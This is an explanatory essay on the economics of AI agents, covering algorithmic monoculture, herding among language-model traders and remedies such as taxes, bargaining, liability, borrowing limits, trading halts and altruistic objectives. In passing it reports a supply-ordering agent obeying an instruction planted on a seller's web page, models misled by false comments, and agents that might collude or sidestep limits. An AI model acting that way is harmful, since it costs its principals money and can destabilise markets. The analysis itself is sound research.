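This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms choose the algorithm, and each has a 43.8% chance of hiring the best candidate instead of the 44.2% it would have if neither used it. They do worse because a shared list gives no second opinion. When the firm that chooses first misses the best candidate, the other firm finds them 73% of the time with its own independent ranking, but only 69% of the time if it takes the next name on the algorithm's list.

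The two firms together do best if only one of them uses the algorithm. A firm that kept its own ranking while its rival used the algorithm would lower its own chance by less than one percentage point and raise its rival's by 2.5 points, but it has no selfish reason to do so.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate two firms' own rankings are, there is always a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves them worse off, provided two conditions hold. First, a firm must do better when the rival that chose before it used a less accurate ranking. Second, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on a ranking must on average be better than the second. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down.

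The losses tend to be small. In the example above, they occur only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59% and 62% of the time. If it is less accurate, adopting it isn't in both firms' interest, and if it is more accurate, both gain from sharing it. In a case Kleinberg and Raghavan computed with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another case the loss is about 4%. Under one common model of ranking, sharing the algorithm has no effect, and under another it can help. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in its own model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there.

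These numbers are a poor guide to financial markets, though. A firm that hires the wrong person leaves a better one for its rival, but a fund that sells by mistake lowers the price for everyone and may force others to sell too.

### Why markets might lose their variety

Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), he imagined a trading program called Val that values assets better than any human. During a long calm period, Val earns more than its human competitors, so investors move their money to it and the humans run out of capital. Hall had seen this happen on a smaller scale. Human traders once raced to react to new employment figures, but no sensible human now expects to make money that way.

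Hall argued that once firms agree on the best kind of model and can feed it all the available data, nobody will have a financial incentive to invest in alternatives. Human traders differ partly because each can take in only so much information, and a program that takes in everything would remove that source of variety. Hall also expected more borrowing, because firms in a crowded strategy must borrow more to earn the same return, as quantitative funds did before August 2007.

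Hall called the prediction an intuition and thought AI might well increase variety at first. The main reason to doubt the prediction is that traders can profit from being different. But an independent model makes much of that profit when the popular one fails, which may be years away, and until then its owners have to justify mediocre returns to their investors.

### Following the crowd

Even separate models could end up making the same trades if they copied one another. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models repeat an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and eight traders act one after another. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did,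 and can buy, sell or do nothing. The price adjusts after each trade. Traders herd when they ignore their own signal and follow the majority.

In one version of the game, the price reflects everything earlier trades reveal, so traders should always follow their own signal. The four models Hansen and Lee tested did so in 61% of decisions on average, and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the figures were 97% for the models and 51% for the professionals.

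In that other version, however, following the signal was often a mistake. Whoever sets the price doesn't know whether there has been any news, so they adjust it too cautiously. After two purchases in a row, the price is only about 58. A trader with a signal knows there has been news and should value the asset at about 69 even if the signal is bad, so that trader should buy. Herding of this kind would have been profitable in more than a third of the models' decisions, but they never did it.

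The models' explanations for their choices suggest that they resisted following the crowd partly because they overlooked the information in other agents' trades. In nearly two-thirds of cases, they worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone. One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52, reasoning that a 30% chance of 100 is worth 30, although the last four trades had all been sales.

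A bank that used such models for trading would probably try to correct this. Hansen and Lee simulated this by telling the models whenever herding was the most profitable choice. In the version with uncertain news, the models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Merely describing them as professional traders trained to maximise profit made little difference. The experiment shows that models can act on advice to herd, but not that a profit motive alone makes them herd.

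In another variation, the researchers used red for good news and green for bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, a mistake that would not cancel out across a market. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

Language models may also be less prone to bubbles than people. Since the 1980s, human traders in laboratory markets have often bid prices far above what an asset could pay out, even when they knew its expected payouts. Hansen and Lee describe a 2025 study by Henning and colleagues in which language models had full information about expected dividends and interest rates, and tended to trade close to the asset's fundamental value. This is encouraging, but the models could calculate that value from the information they had, which is rarely possible for a real share.

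### Similar models and false information

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measures how similarly seven language models trade. The researchers gave each model the same 64 market situations and recorded how much it would buy or sell. Because any competent trader buys what is underpriced, they removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and value, then compared the rest.

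Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability were more alike in their remaining choices. The evidence for this link is weaker than 21 independent observations would provide, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs. Whether the same company had made both models had no detectable effect. Averaging over many models could remove only about half of the variance in a single model's remaining choices, because the other half was common to the models, like ρσ² in the formula above.

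The researchers then put language models into a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the language models received a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. The more random traders the models replaced, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The models' similarity did no harm here because they were all roughly right about the value.

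In a further test, every language model saw eight comments each round, all saying that the estimate was 25–30% too high and that traders should use a lower figure. When only language models traded, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as when only random traders traded. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. With neutral comments, all three had always traded in the right direction.

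This was a severe test because the comments told the models what to do. An obedient model would have gone wrong whether or not it resembled the others. The random traders read nothing, so false comments could not mislead them. People do fall for rumours, so human traders would have been a fairer comparison. Because each market contained only one kind of language model, the experiment also did not test whether models from different companies are similar enough to cause this much damage.

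Ross and colleagues connect their findings to a collective action problem. Each firm has reason to use the most capable model it can get, even if everyone would be safer with a wider variety of models in use.

### What makes everyone sell at once

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on Ross and colleagues' estimate. Each agent forms a view of 20 shares, adjusts its client's portfolio and runs an automatic risk check every day. Half the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of more than 15%. The shares' underlying returns come from US data for 1990–2022.

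Kohli's main measure is how far the agents push the whole market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The drop was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%.

Replacing the dominant model provider with ten equal ones left the worst-case fall practically unchanged. In September 2026, that provider accounted for about 80% of chatbot use worldwide. At that level of concentration, the agents' opinions were only as varied as those of two independent investors, and perfect diversity of providers would have raised that number only to 3.5.

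An agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions distort the prices of individual shares but have little effect on the market as a whole. The risk checks, however, make many agents reduce their holdings of all shares at the same time. Partly because they act faster, the agents caused worst-case falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered dates.

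Giving the agents' risk checks different settings cut the worst-case fall by about half. Also spreading sales over five days and limiting the agents' daily trading brought the cut to 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. But an agent that gives no weight to other people's losses has no reason to choose an unusual setting, even when it costs its own client nothing.

Concentration mattered when only one provider's model failed. If false pessimism affected only the largest provider's agents, the market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached every provider, having more of them did not help. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also argues that using different underlying models does not remove the risk as long as the agents interact in the same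 environment.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the crash of early 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, but not the longer decline of 2008, when they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

The finding about providers depends on the simulated agents mostly choosing between shares, whereas real agents could all decide to leave the stock market. Kohli also left out bargain hunters, who might soften the falls, and traders who sell ahead of the agents, who might make the falls worse. The 63% figure is therefore a reason to try varying the risk checks, but it isn't a forecast of the effect in real markets.

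### Why the results differ

Hansen and Lee's agents look independent and Ross and colleagues' look alike, but both groups may be behaving the same way with different information. In both experiments, the models relied heavily on the information about the asset's value in their instructions. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal, so relying on it led to different trades, whereas Ross and colleagues gave every trader the same comments, so relying on them led to the same mistake. If this explanation is right, firms that buy different models but give them the same news will get less variety in their trading than they expect.

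The signal game and the bubble experiment also differed from a run in that an agent could calculate a good answer without guessing what others would do. In a run, the right choice depends on what the others do, and copies of a single model came to different conclusions about that. So agents running the same model do not always behave identically, even when everyone would be better off if they did.

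An agent's instructions can matter more than the model it uses. Hansen and Lee's models herded when told that herding would be profitable, Lopez-Lira's momentum traders followed the trend because that was their role, and Kohli's agents sold because their risk rules required it. A fund that gives its agent a strict loss limit has already decided much of what the agent will do in a crisis, whichever model it uses.

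The choice of models adds to the uncertainty. Hansen and Lee used models from 2024 and early 2025, and even those differed, with Llama 3, for instance, giving more weight to earlier trades than the others did. Ross and colleagues' models were mostly newer, but many were small, and none was close in ability to the strongest models of late 2026. If similarity does rise with ability, the strongest models may be more alike than any in these experiments.

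### How much trading firms delegate

These risks depend on how much trading firms delegate to agents, which so far seems to be little. Drawing on a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work. In November, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

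*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey of how firms use AI, conducted by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. Business Quarter reports that 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all financial services, and a firm whose agent answers customers' questions counts as much as one whose agent trades billions, so the survey does not show what share of trading is done by agents.

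In November 2026, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Like his speech two years earlier, this was a warning about what such agents could do.

Private investors already use AI widely, though mostly for information or advice. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% said they used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. A person who approves each trade may delay or refuse it, but if thousands of people accept the same advice on the same day, prices move much as they would if agents had traded for them. Monoculture can therefore become a problem even before investors let agents trade on their own.

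The sums that trading agents manage may still be modest. Even in Kohli's lowest scenario, agents manage 1% of the market, which for US shares would be more than $500 billion. By comparison, one of the largest digital advice platforms reports advising on about $345 billion, and its clients don't necessarily use autonomous agents.

The FCA's *The Mills Review* predicts that as firms and consumers delegate more to agents, risks will shift from harm within a single firm towards harm across the system. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on Project Logos, which places language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers. Breeden said one aim is to find out which design features lead agents to herd. In such a market, researchers could vary the models, the information and the risk rules one at a time to measure how much each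 contributes to herding.

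## Making agents pay: taxes, bargaining, liability and limits

A loyal agent gives no weight to other people's losses, but it responds to anything that costs its principal money. Taxes, bargains, liability and legal limits all rely on this. They change what the principal pays or what the agent may do, whereas attempts to build concern for others into an agent try to change its objective.

### A tax on use

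On the fishing ground, each day of fishing earns *A* − *bX* after costs. Suppose an authority charges *t* dollars per day. Users then behave as they would on a poorer ground, with *A* − *t* in place of *A*, and their total is

*X* = *N*(*A* − *t*)/(*b*(*N* + 1)).

A planner would choose *A*/(2*b*). Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *A*(*N* − 1)/(2*N*).

The tax is zero for a single user, 0.25*A* for two users, and 0.45*A* for ten. With *A* at $110 and *b* at $1, ten users each pay $49.50 per day of fishing. Each then fishes for 60.5/11 = 5.5 days, so the total is 55 days, which matches the planner's level. At that point, one more day by any user would lower the combined earnings of the other nine by $49.50, so the tax equals the harm that the user would otherwise ignore.

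The tax has to match the harm from an extra day of fishing at the planner's level, which is smaller than the harm at the untaxed level. At the untaxed level, an extra day costs the other users $90. If an authority measured this harm and charged $90 a day, fishing would fall to about 18 days and the total surplus would be $1,669. That is more than the $1,000 the ten users earn without a tax, but far less than the possible $3,025.

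Even the correct tax leaves the users worse off if the authority keeps the money. A day earns $55 before tax and $5.50 after it, so each user ends the season with $30.25 instead of the $100 they would have made without the tax, while the authority collects $2,722.50. Returning the money in equal shares solves this, but each user then gets back a tenth of their own payments, so the charge has to rise to $55 to have the same effect. Each user then ends the season with $302.50.

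Principals may also respond by changing their instructions. When they can see each other's instructions, *N* users who tell their agents to fish aggressively fish as much as *N*² ordinary users would. The tax therefore has to be *A*(*N*² − 1)/(2*N*²). For two users this is 0.375*A*, 50% more than before.

To set the tax, the authority needs to know how many separate interests there are, what a day on an unfished ground would earn, and how crowding reduces that. The formula leaves out *b* only because earnings fall in a straight line as crowding increases. The users know more about their earnings than the authority does, and they have reason to understate them, since a lower *A* means a lower tax. Counting what AI agents do may be easier than counting days at sea, because requests and trades leave records. Pricing the harm is harder. A $9 million charge per sale was right for the ten funds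 because each sale cost the other nine that much, but the same sale might harm nobody on a calm day with many willing buyers.

### A price or a limit

The authority could instead limit each user to 5.5 days. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, argued that in principle a regulator needs the same information to set the right tax as to set the right limit, although economists often prefer taxes on the grounds that they require less. With complete knowledge, either gives the same result. The results differ when the regulator is unsure how much restraint will cost the users. A tax fixes what users will pay to avoid restraint but leaves the amount of restraint uncertain, and a limit does the opposite.

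Suppose a web host wants crawlers to make about ten million fewer requests a day. It expects each million to cost the crawlers' operators $1,000 more to give up than the one before, with the tenth costing $15,000. The true cost of each million is equally likely to be $4,000 higher or $4,000 lower than it expects. If the host charges $15,000 per million requests, the operators cut six million when costs are high and 14 million when they are low. If it instead limits requests to ten million below the current level, they cut ten million either way.

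When the server has plenty of spare capacity, each million requests avoided might save the host $15,000, however many the operators have already cut. The charge is then better by $8,000 a day on average, because operators cut more when cutting is cheap. When the server is close to overload, avoiding another million might save the host $23,000 after the first six million but only $7,000 after 14 million. The limit is then better by $8,000 a day, because under the charge operators might cut only six million, when further cuts would still save the host a lot.

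Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a price over a limit is

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″)/(2*C*″²),

where *C*″ is how fast the cost of further restraint rises, *B*″ (a negative number) is how fast its benefit falls, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost. With σ² at 16 and *C*″ at 1, the example gives 8 when *B*″ is 0 and −8 when it is −2. A limit is better whenever the benefit falls faster than the cost rises. Uncertainty about the benefit makes no difference unless it is linked to uncertainty about the cost.

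Prices also work badly when each further cut in activity costs agents about the same, because a small error in the price then causes a large error in how much they cut back. This could easily happen with AI agents. If a thousand crawlers all gain the same small amount from every request, a charge just below that amount stops no requests and a charge just above it stops them all.

Having many users normally favours a price over a quantity limit, because their unexpected responses partly cancel out, making the total more predictable. In Weitzman's version with *n* similar producers, the *B*″ term is multiplied by ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*, where ρ is the correlation between their costs. The average error of *N* pricing models shrinks in the same way. Monoculture could remove this advantage, because if one model decides for everyone, the regulator faces, in effect, one very large user.

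Whether a tax or a quota works better also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report Weitzman's later finding that a tax does better than tradable quotas in fisheries where nobody knows how fast the stock will grow. A fixed quota can allow too many fish to be caught in a bad year, whereas with a tax on each fish landed, boats stop once the remaining fish are too scarce to be worth catching.

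Many AI agents work across borders, where no single authority can set either instrument. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) found that when governments face independent uncertainties, each does best to apply the original rule to its own benefits and costs. A government that chooses its instrument this way may still regulate too lightly, because it has little reason to count the benefits of restraint to people abroad.

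### Coase's bargain

Ronald Coase thought economists had been too quick to recommend taxes. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that harm is reciprocal, because stopping a factory's smoke helps the neighbours but hurts the factory. The aim should therefore be to avoid the more serious harm. If the two sides can bargain at no cost, they will reach that outcome themselves, whichever of them the law favours.

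In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy three tons a year and three destroy six, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If it would earn the rancher $2 and the rancher has to pay for damage, keeping it would lose $1. If the rancher does not have to pay, the farmer can offer $2.50 to have it removed, and both gain. If the steer would earn $4, the rancher keeps it in either case, because the damages and the farmer's best offer are both only $3. The liability rule therefore affects who pays but not the size of the herd.

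Bargaining can also lead to better outcomes than compensation alone. Coase described a field whose crop costs $10 to grow and sells for $12, next to a herd that destroys $3 worth of the crop. If the rancher compensates the farmer in full, the farmer still makes $2 and keeps planting, even though it now costs $10 to produce $9 worth of crops. The rancher would do better to pay the farmer, say, $2.50 to leave the field unplanted than to pay $3 in compensation.

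The argument depends on clear legal rights and low bargaining costs. Nobody can buy or sell a right until the law establishes who holds it. Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption" because people have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. Sometimes a single firm can avoid this bargaining by buying out everyone involved. Coase thought government regulation might well do better for smoke that affects a vast number of people, although he believed that economists generally overestimated its advantages.

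Free negotiation and enforceable contracts would not be enough even for the ten fishers if nobody had to sign. Suppose those who sign set their total fishing at the level that is best for them as a group, and the rest fish as they like. If two sign, each ends up with $60.50, less than the $100 they had before, because the other eight fish more. If eight sign, each gets about $95. The signers gain only when nine sign, with $149 each, but the tenth then earns $1,344 by staying out, so everyone would rather be the tenth. The group could make the deal conditional on all ten signatures, which would raise their combined income by $2,025, but then each fisher could refuse to sign unless promised a large share of that gain.

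### Could AI agents bargain for everyone?

If large groups fail to bargain because negotiating costs too much, software that negotiates almost for free might make such bargaining possible. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) makes this case. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In its scenario, everyone has an AI agent that acts on their preferences and deals with millions of other agents. The agent of a family whose child has asthma asks approaching delivery trucks for a high price for diesel fumes, and each truck's agent decides whether to pay or take another street. The price drops to zero if a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital. Ten thousand residents could instantly form a coalition against a polluting factory.

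There is little evidence yet about how such bargaining would work. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to understand. They leave the overall effect on welfare to future research. Congestion is a serious possibility, since maintainers of free software already struggle with reports that take almost no effort to write with AI.

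Even when bargaining is fast, people can lie about what they would accept. Krier discusses a homeowner who demands an absurd sum to allow a developer to put up an ugly building. The proposed solution is a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single offer. Everyone receives a common price, so entering a higher figure does not increase anyone's payment.

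Suppose there are 100 homeowners whose true minimums are spread evenly from $0 to $20,000. The building would cost them $1 million altogether and is worth $1.2 million to the developer, so it should go ahead. But a common price that satisfies every homeowner has to be about $20,000, or $2 million in total, so the developer gives up. The developer could afford $12,000 each, but about forty homeowners would then get less than their minimums. Paying each homeowner the figure they entered would be cheaper if they were honest, but it would reward them for exaggerating. The most reluctant homeowner has a reason to exaggerate under the common price too, because that homeowner's figure sets the price.

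George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that, under fairly broad conditions, the chance that a voluntary scheme will agree on a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the number of people with private valuations grows. This holds even if talking takes no time or effort, and a loyal AI agent would still exaggerate if that helped its client.

To discourage excessive demands, Krier suggests taxing homeowners on whatever value they claim and making any group that blocks a project compensate everyone who loses by the decision. These measures might work, but somebody would have to impose them on homeowners who would rather not take part. The scheme would then be closer to a tax with very detailed rates than to Coase's voluntary bargain.

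The law also has to settle who starts with which right. Krier accepts this, and would begin with existing law and change it democratically. The starting point affects more than who pays, since a poor farmer who urgently needs money may sell the right to clean air cheaply. In the case of the ten funds, each has the right to sell, so the other nine would have to pay it to hold. They could offer anything up to the $9 million they would lose, while the fund needs only $2 million to be better off. Any fund could therefore threaten to sell just to collect the payment. Coase recognised that a rancher might enlarge a herd for the same reason, but regarded this as manoeuvring before the agreement that would have no lasting effect. Such threats might be harder to dismiss if an agent could make thousands of them a day.

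People without agents could not take part in the bargaining. Krier proposes giving everyone a basic agent, as courts provide public defenders, perhaps through vouchers. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite early studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users, so a basic agent might not protect its user much against an expensive one. They suggest giving each person an equal amount of a special currency that their agent can use to bid for shared resources. They concede that stronger agents may still bid more skilfully, and that people who have no agent or don't want one would need some other arrangement. A system that pays compensation must also keep out fake identities, because one person could create thousands and claim compensation for each. Agents also cannot consult people who are not yet born, for example about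 the fish they would want to catch.

AI bargaining is most promising where there are few parties, the rights are clear and use is easy to count. A web host that can block a crawler and the company that runs the crawler are in roughly this position. They could agree on a price per page and have software handle the payments. But some crawlers use millions of disguised addresses, which can prevent the host from identifying the operator and negotiating with it.

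### Liability and shared causes

Liability works like a tax paid after the harm. If a fund owed the other nine funds $9 million for the effect of its sale, its agent would not sell. A court can estimate the harm after it happens, but it has to find out who caused it. If victims can trace only one harmful act in three, an agent expects to pay for a third of the damage, so the court would have to award three times the actual loss to restore the full incentive to avoid harm.

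Tracing harm is hard even with a single AI agent. The supply-ordering agent in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* follows an instruction on a seller's web page to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and it places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Following the legal economist Steven Shavell, the book argues that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can reduce it, each needs to bear some liability, or it will spend too little on prevention.

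According to the book, the law does not yet do this. An employee who approves an agent's final step may be exposed to liability even when the designer of the faulty component is not. European Union rules now treat software as a product, and presume it was defective if there is damage and the defendants withhold technical evidence that a court has ordered them to disclose. But the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. As of October 2026, no legal system had worked out how to divide responsibility among the model's developer, the suppliers of its tools, the company using it and the human reviewer.

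The book's main remedy is a record linking the data an agent read to the action it took and the effects. Such records would help a court divide the blame for the forty orders. They would help much less when the agents of many principals cause harm together. For the ten funds, perfect records would show ten lawful sales, and the law does not generally make a seller compensate other owners for a fall in the market price.

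The usual legal test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant, also fails when many agents cause a harm together. Suppose a server fails if more than five crawlers visit at once. A failure costs the host and its readers $100,000, and each visit is worth $15,000 to the crawler's operator. If ten visit, each operator can truthfully say that the server would have failed anyway. If a court instead divided the damage equally, each operator would pay $10,000 for a visit worth $15,000, so all ten would come back. Together they would gain $50,000 after paying for the damage, whereas five visits would have earned $75,000 and harmed no one. Charging every operator the full $100,000 would deter enough of them to prevent the failure, but if ten came anyway, they would pay $1 million for $100,000 of damage. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a similar result about teams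 in 1982, showing that, in general, no way of dividing a joint result exactly among the members gives each of them the right incentive.

Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible sources of harm by AI agents, from flaws in the underlying model to problems that emerge only when agents interact. They propose treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. This makes sense for agents that one organisation runs, or that several organisations have deliberately set to work together. But if the agents belong to *N* independent principals who split the bill equally, each principal pays only 1/*N* of the harm its own agent adds, which is the same share that each user of the fishing ground took into account when there was no rule.

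### Limits on borrowing

Financial regulators mostly use limits. Banks must fund part of their assets with their owners' money, called capital, and international rules require extra capital from the largest banks according to how much damage their failure could do. These rules come close to a charge for a systemic externality. Hedge funds generally face no equivalent capital requirement, and how much they can borrow depends largely on the margin their lenders and clearing houses demand.

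The ten indebted funds show why such limits are hard to design. When they could hold ten times their equity, a 1% fall in the price forced each to sell $9 million at once. Suppose a regulator allows only nine times equity, and each fund holds $90 million on its $10 million of equity. After the same fall, the holding is worth $89.1 million and the equity is $9.1 million, a ratio of 9.8. If the limit still applies, the fund can hold only $81.9 million and must sell $7.2 million. The stricter rule prevents only a fifth of the first round of forced selling.

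If the regulator lets funds exceed nine times equity after a shock, nobody has to sell, because they remain within their lenders' limit of ten. The safety margin helps only if funds can use it when prices fall. For this reason, international banking rules let regulators raise capital requirements in good times and lower them in a crisis, and European rules make clearing houses take steps to prevent sudden jumps in margin requirements. Both require the regulator to recognise a boom while it is happening. A loyal agent will also look for ways around a limit that costs its client money, for instance by taking the same risk through a contract that the rule does not count as borrowing.

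### Do trading halts help?

Trading halts act later, once prices are falling. The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. A pause gives buyers time to find out whether there is a reason for the fall. In the 2010 flash crash, prices rebounded after a pause of five seconds.

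But a halt also gives traders a reason to sell before it starts. Suppose trading will stop once the price has fallen by 7%, and each of the ten funds' sales lowers it by 1%. Only seven funds can sell before the halt. An agent that might have waited for more news now has to act first or risk being unable to sell. If the halt lasts, it still helps the ten funds as a group, which end up with the equivalent of $951 million instead of $930 million. If the other three sell as soon as trading resumes, the halt has only made the funds race to sell first. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam formalized this argument in 1994, and economists now call the rush to sell before a halt the magnet effect.

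The best-known example is from China, which introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall ended it for the day. On 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, the market hit the first threshold, reopened and reached the second within minutes. Regulators then suspended the rule. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second, though some of the selling would probably have happened anyway.

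Other evidence is less alarming. US trading stopped at the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, and the market did not fall as far as 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed the market. But the exchanges were judging a system they run themselves, and the index still closed down more than 7% on three of the four days. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened on those days without a halt.

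Studies of limits on individual shares avoid part of this problem because they cover many more cases. In Taiwan, a 2003 study by David Cho and colleagues found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but it found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. In Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction, a 2007 study by David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no sign that traders rushed to trade before the limit was reached. A brief pause that quickly leads to a new price may therefore cause less of a rush than a long closure. All this evidence comes from markets without AI agents that can reason about a halt. Such agents might be much better than people at working out when a halt is near, and quicker to sell ahead of it.

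### A stop for AI trading

In June 2026, Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails for AI trading, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a market meltdown. This was a question for the Bank of England's simulation work to explore, not yet a proposal. Breeden also said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that having a person approve everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic.

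Tomašev and colleagues suggest a more selective approach, in which automated monitors freeze a malfunctioning agent or hold back a suspicious transaction, and people review only the difficult cases. This suits a faulty agent, such as one that repeatedly sells the same shares by mistake. But a monitor that examined each of the ten funds' agents separately would find nothing wrong. A trading halt triggered by a fall in the market price would work whether or not any model was faulty.

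If the stop applied only to AI agents, the authorities would have to know which orders came from them, including orders that a person had approved with one click. The stop would also shut out any AI agents that were ready to buy. In a market where AI agents did most of the trading, people who still had to sell could find almost no buyers.

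## Building concern for others into the agent

As an alternative to taxes and limits, a developer or regulator could change the agent's goal so that it counts other people's losses even when its principal doesn't have to pay for them. One question Breeden raised in June 2026 for the Bank of England's market simulations was whether trading agents' goals could include public policy objectives. Nobody has yet worked out what such a goal would contain, but the fishing model shows what it could achieve and what problems it would face.

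### A weight on other users' earnings

Suppose each agent on the fishing ground counts a dollar earned by another user as worth λ dollars to its own principal. At λ = 0 it is the loyal agent of the basic model, and at λ = 1 it cares about every user equally. An extra day of fishing earns *A* − *bX*. It costs the agent's own principal *bx*ᵢ on other days and costs the other users *b*(*X* − *x*ᵢ), of which the agent now counts a share λ. It stops adding days when

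*A* − *bX* = *bx*ᵢ + λ*b*(*X* − *x*ᵢ).

If all *N* agents have the same λ below 1, they all fish for the same number of days, and the total is

*X* = *NA*/(*b*(*N* + 1 + λ(*N* − 1))).

At λ = 0 this is the old equilibrium. At λ = 1 it is *A*/(2*b*), the planner's level.

Even a little concern helps a lot if everybody has it. With ten users, *A* at $110 and *b* at $1, a λ of 0.1 raises each user's income from $100 to $162, and a λ of 0.5 raises it to $277, out of a possible $302.50.

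In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add α times everyone's total payoff to each player's own payoff, and ask how large α must be before the best outcome is a Nash equilibrium. This is equivalent to setting λ to α/(1 + α). In the overuse model, the best outcome requires λ = 1, which λ approaches only as α grows without limit, so the model's "selfishness level" is infinite. However, this measure doesn't account for outcomes that are close to the best, and an α of 1, or a λ of 0.5, already secures 92% of the surplus.

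In some other cases, concern makes no difference until it reaches a threshold, such as a weight of about 0.22 for the ten funds. For the four-player public-goods game, Apt and Schäfer's formula gives a λ of 0.5.

Full concern (λ = 1) also has a drawback, because when agents care only about the total, any division of the 55 days is an equilibrium, including one in which a single user fishes all of them. At a λ just below 1, the users share the days equally and lose almost nothing.

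Concern for others can also keep agents in a bad arrangement. Suppose two companies split the $300 cost of a server, though each could rent a smaller one for $100. Two selfish agents would both leave, and the companies would pay $200 in total. But an agent with a λ of 1 sees that leaving alone would save its own company $50 and cost the other an extra $150, so both agents stay. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, found that this can happen in traffic too. When a few equally large users share a network whose delays rise linearly with traffic, total delay in the worst equilibrium can be 2.5 times the minimum if the users are selfish, and three times the minimum if they are fully altruistic. But altruism improves the best equilibrium, so agents that can talk to each other should be able to avoid the worst one.

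### One considerate agent among nine selfish ones

All this assumes that every agent has the same λ. If one of the ten agents adopts λ = 1 while the other nine stay selfish, it wants to add days only if total fishing is below 55. The other nine alone fish far more than that, so it stops fishing altogether and its principal earns nothing.

The other nine increase their fishing from 10 days each to 11, so total use falls only from 100 days to 99, or from 0.909 to 0.900 of *A*/*b*. The nine earn $121 each instead of $100. The considerate agent has chosen correctly by its own standard, since the ten users' combined income has risen by $89, but its principal has lost $100 and the fishing ground has barely improved.

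Partial concern is enough to produce this result. A lone agent stops fishing once λ reaches 1/(*N* − 1), which is 1/9 for ten users. If all ten agents had that weight, each user would earn $168.

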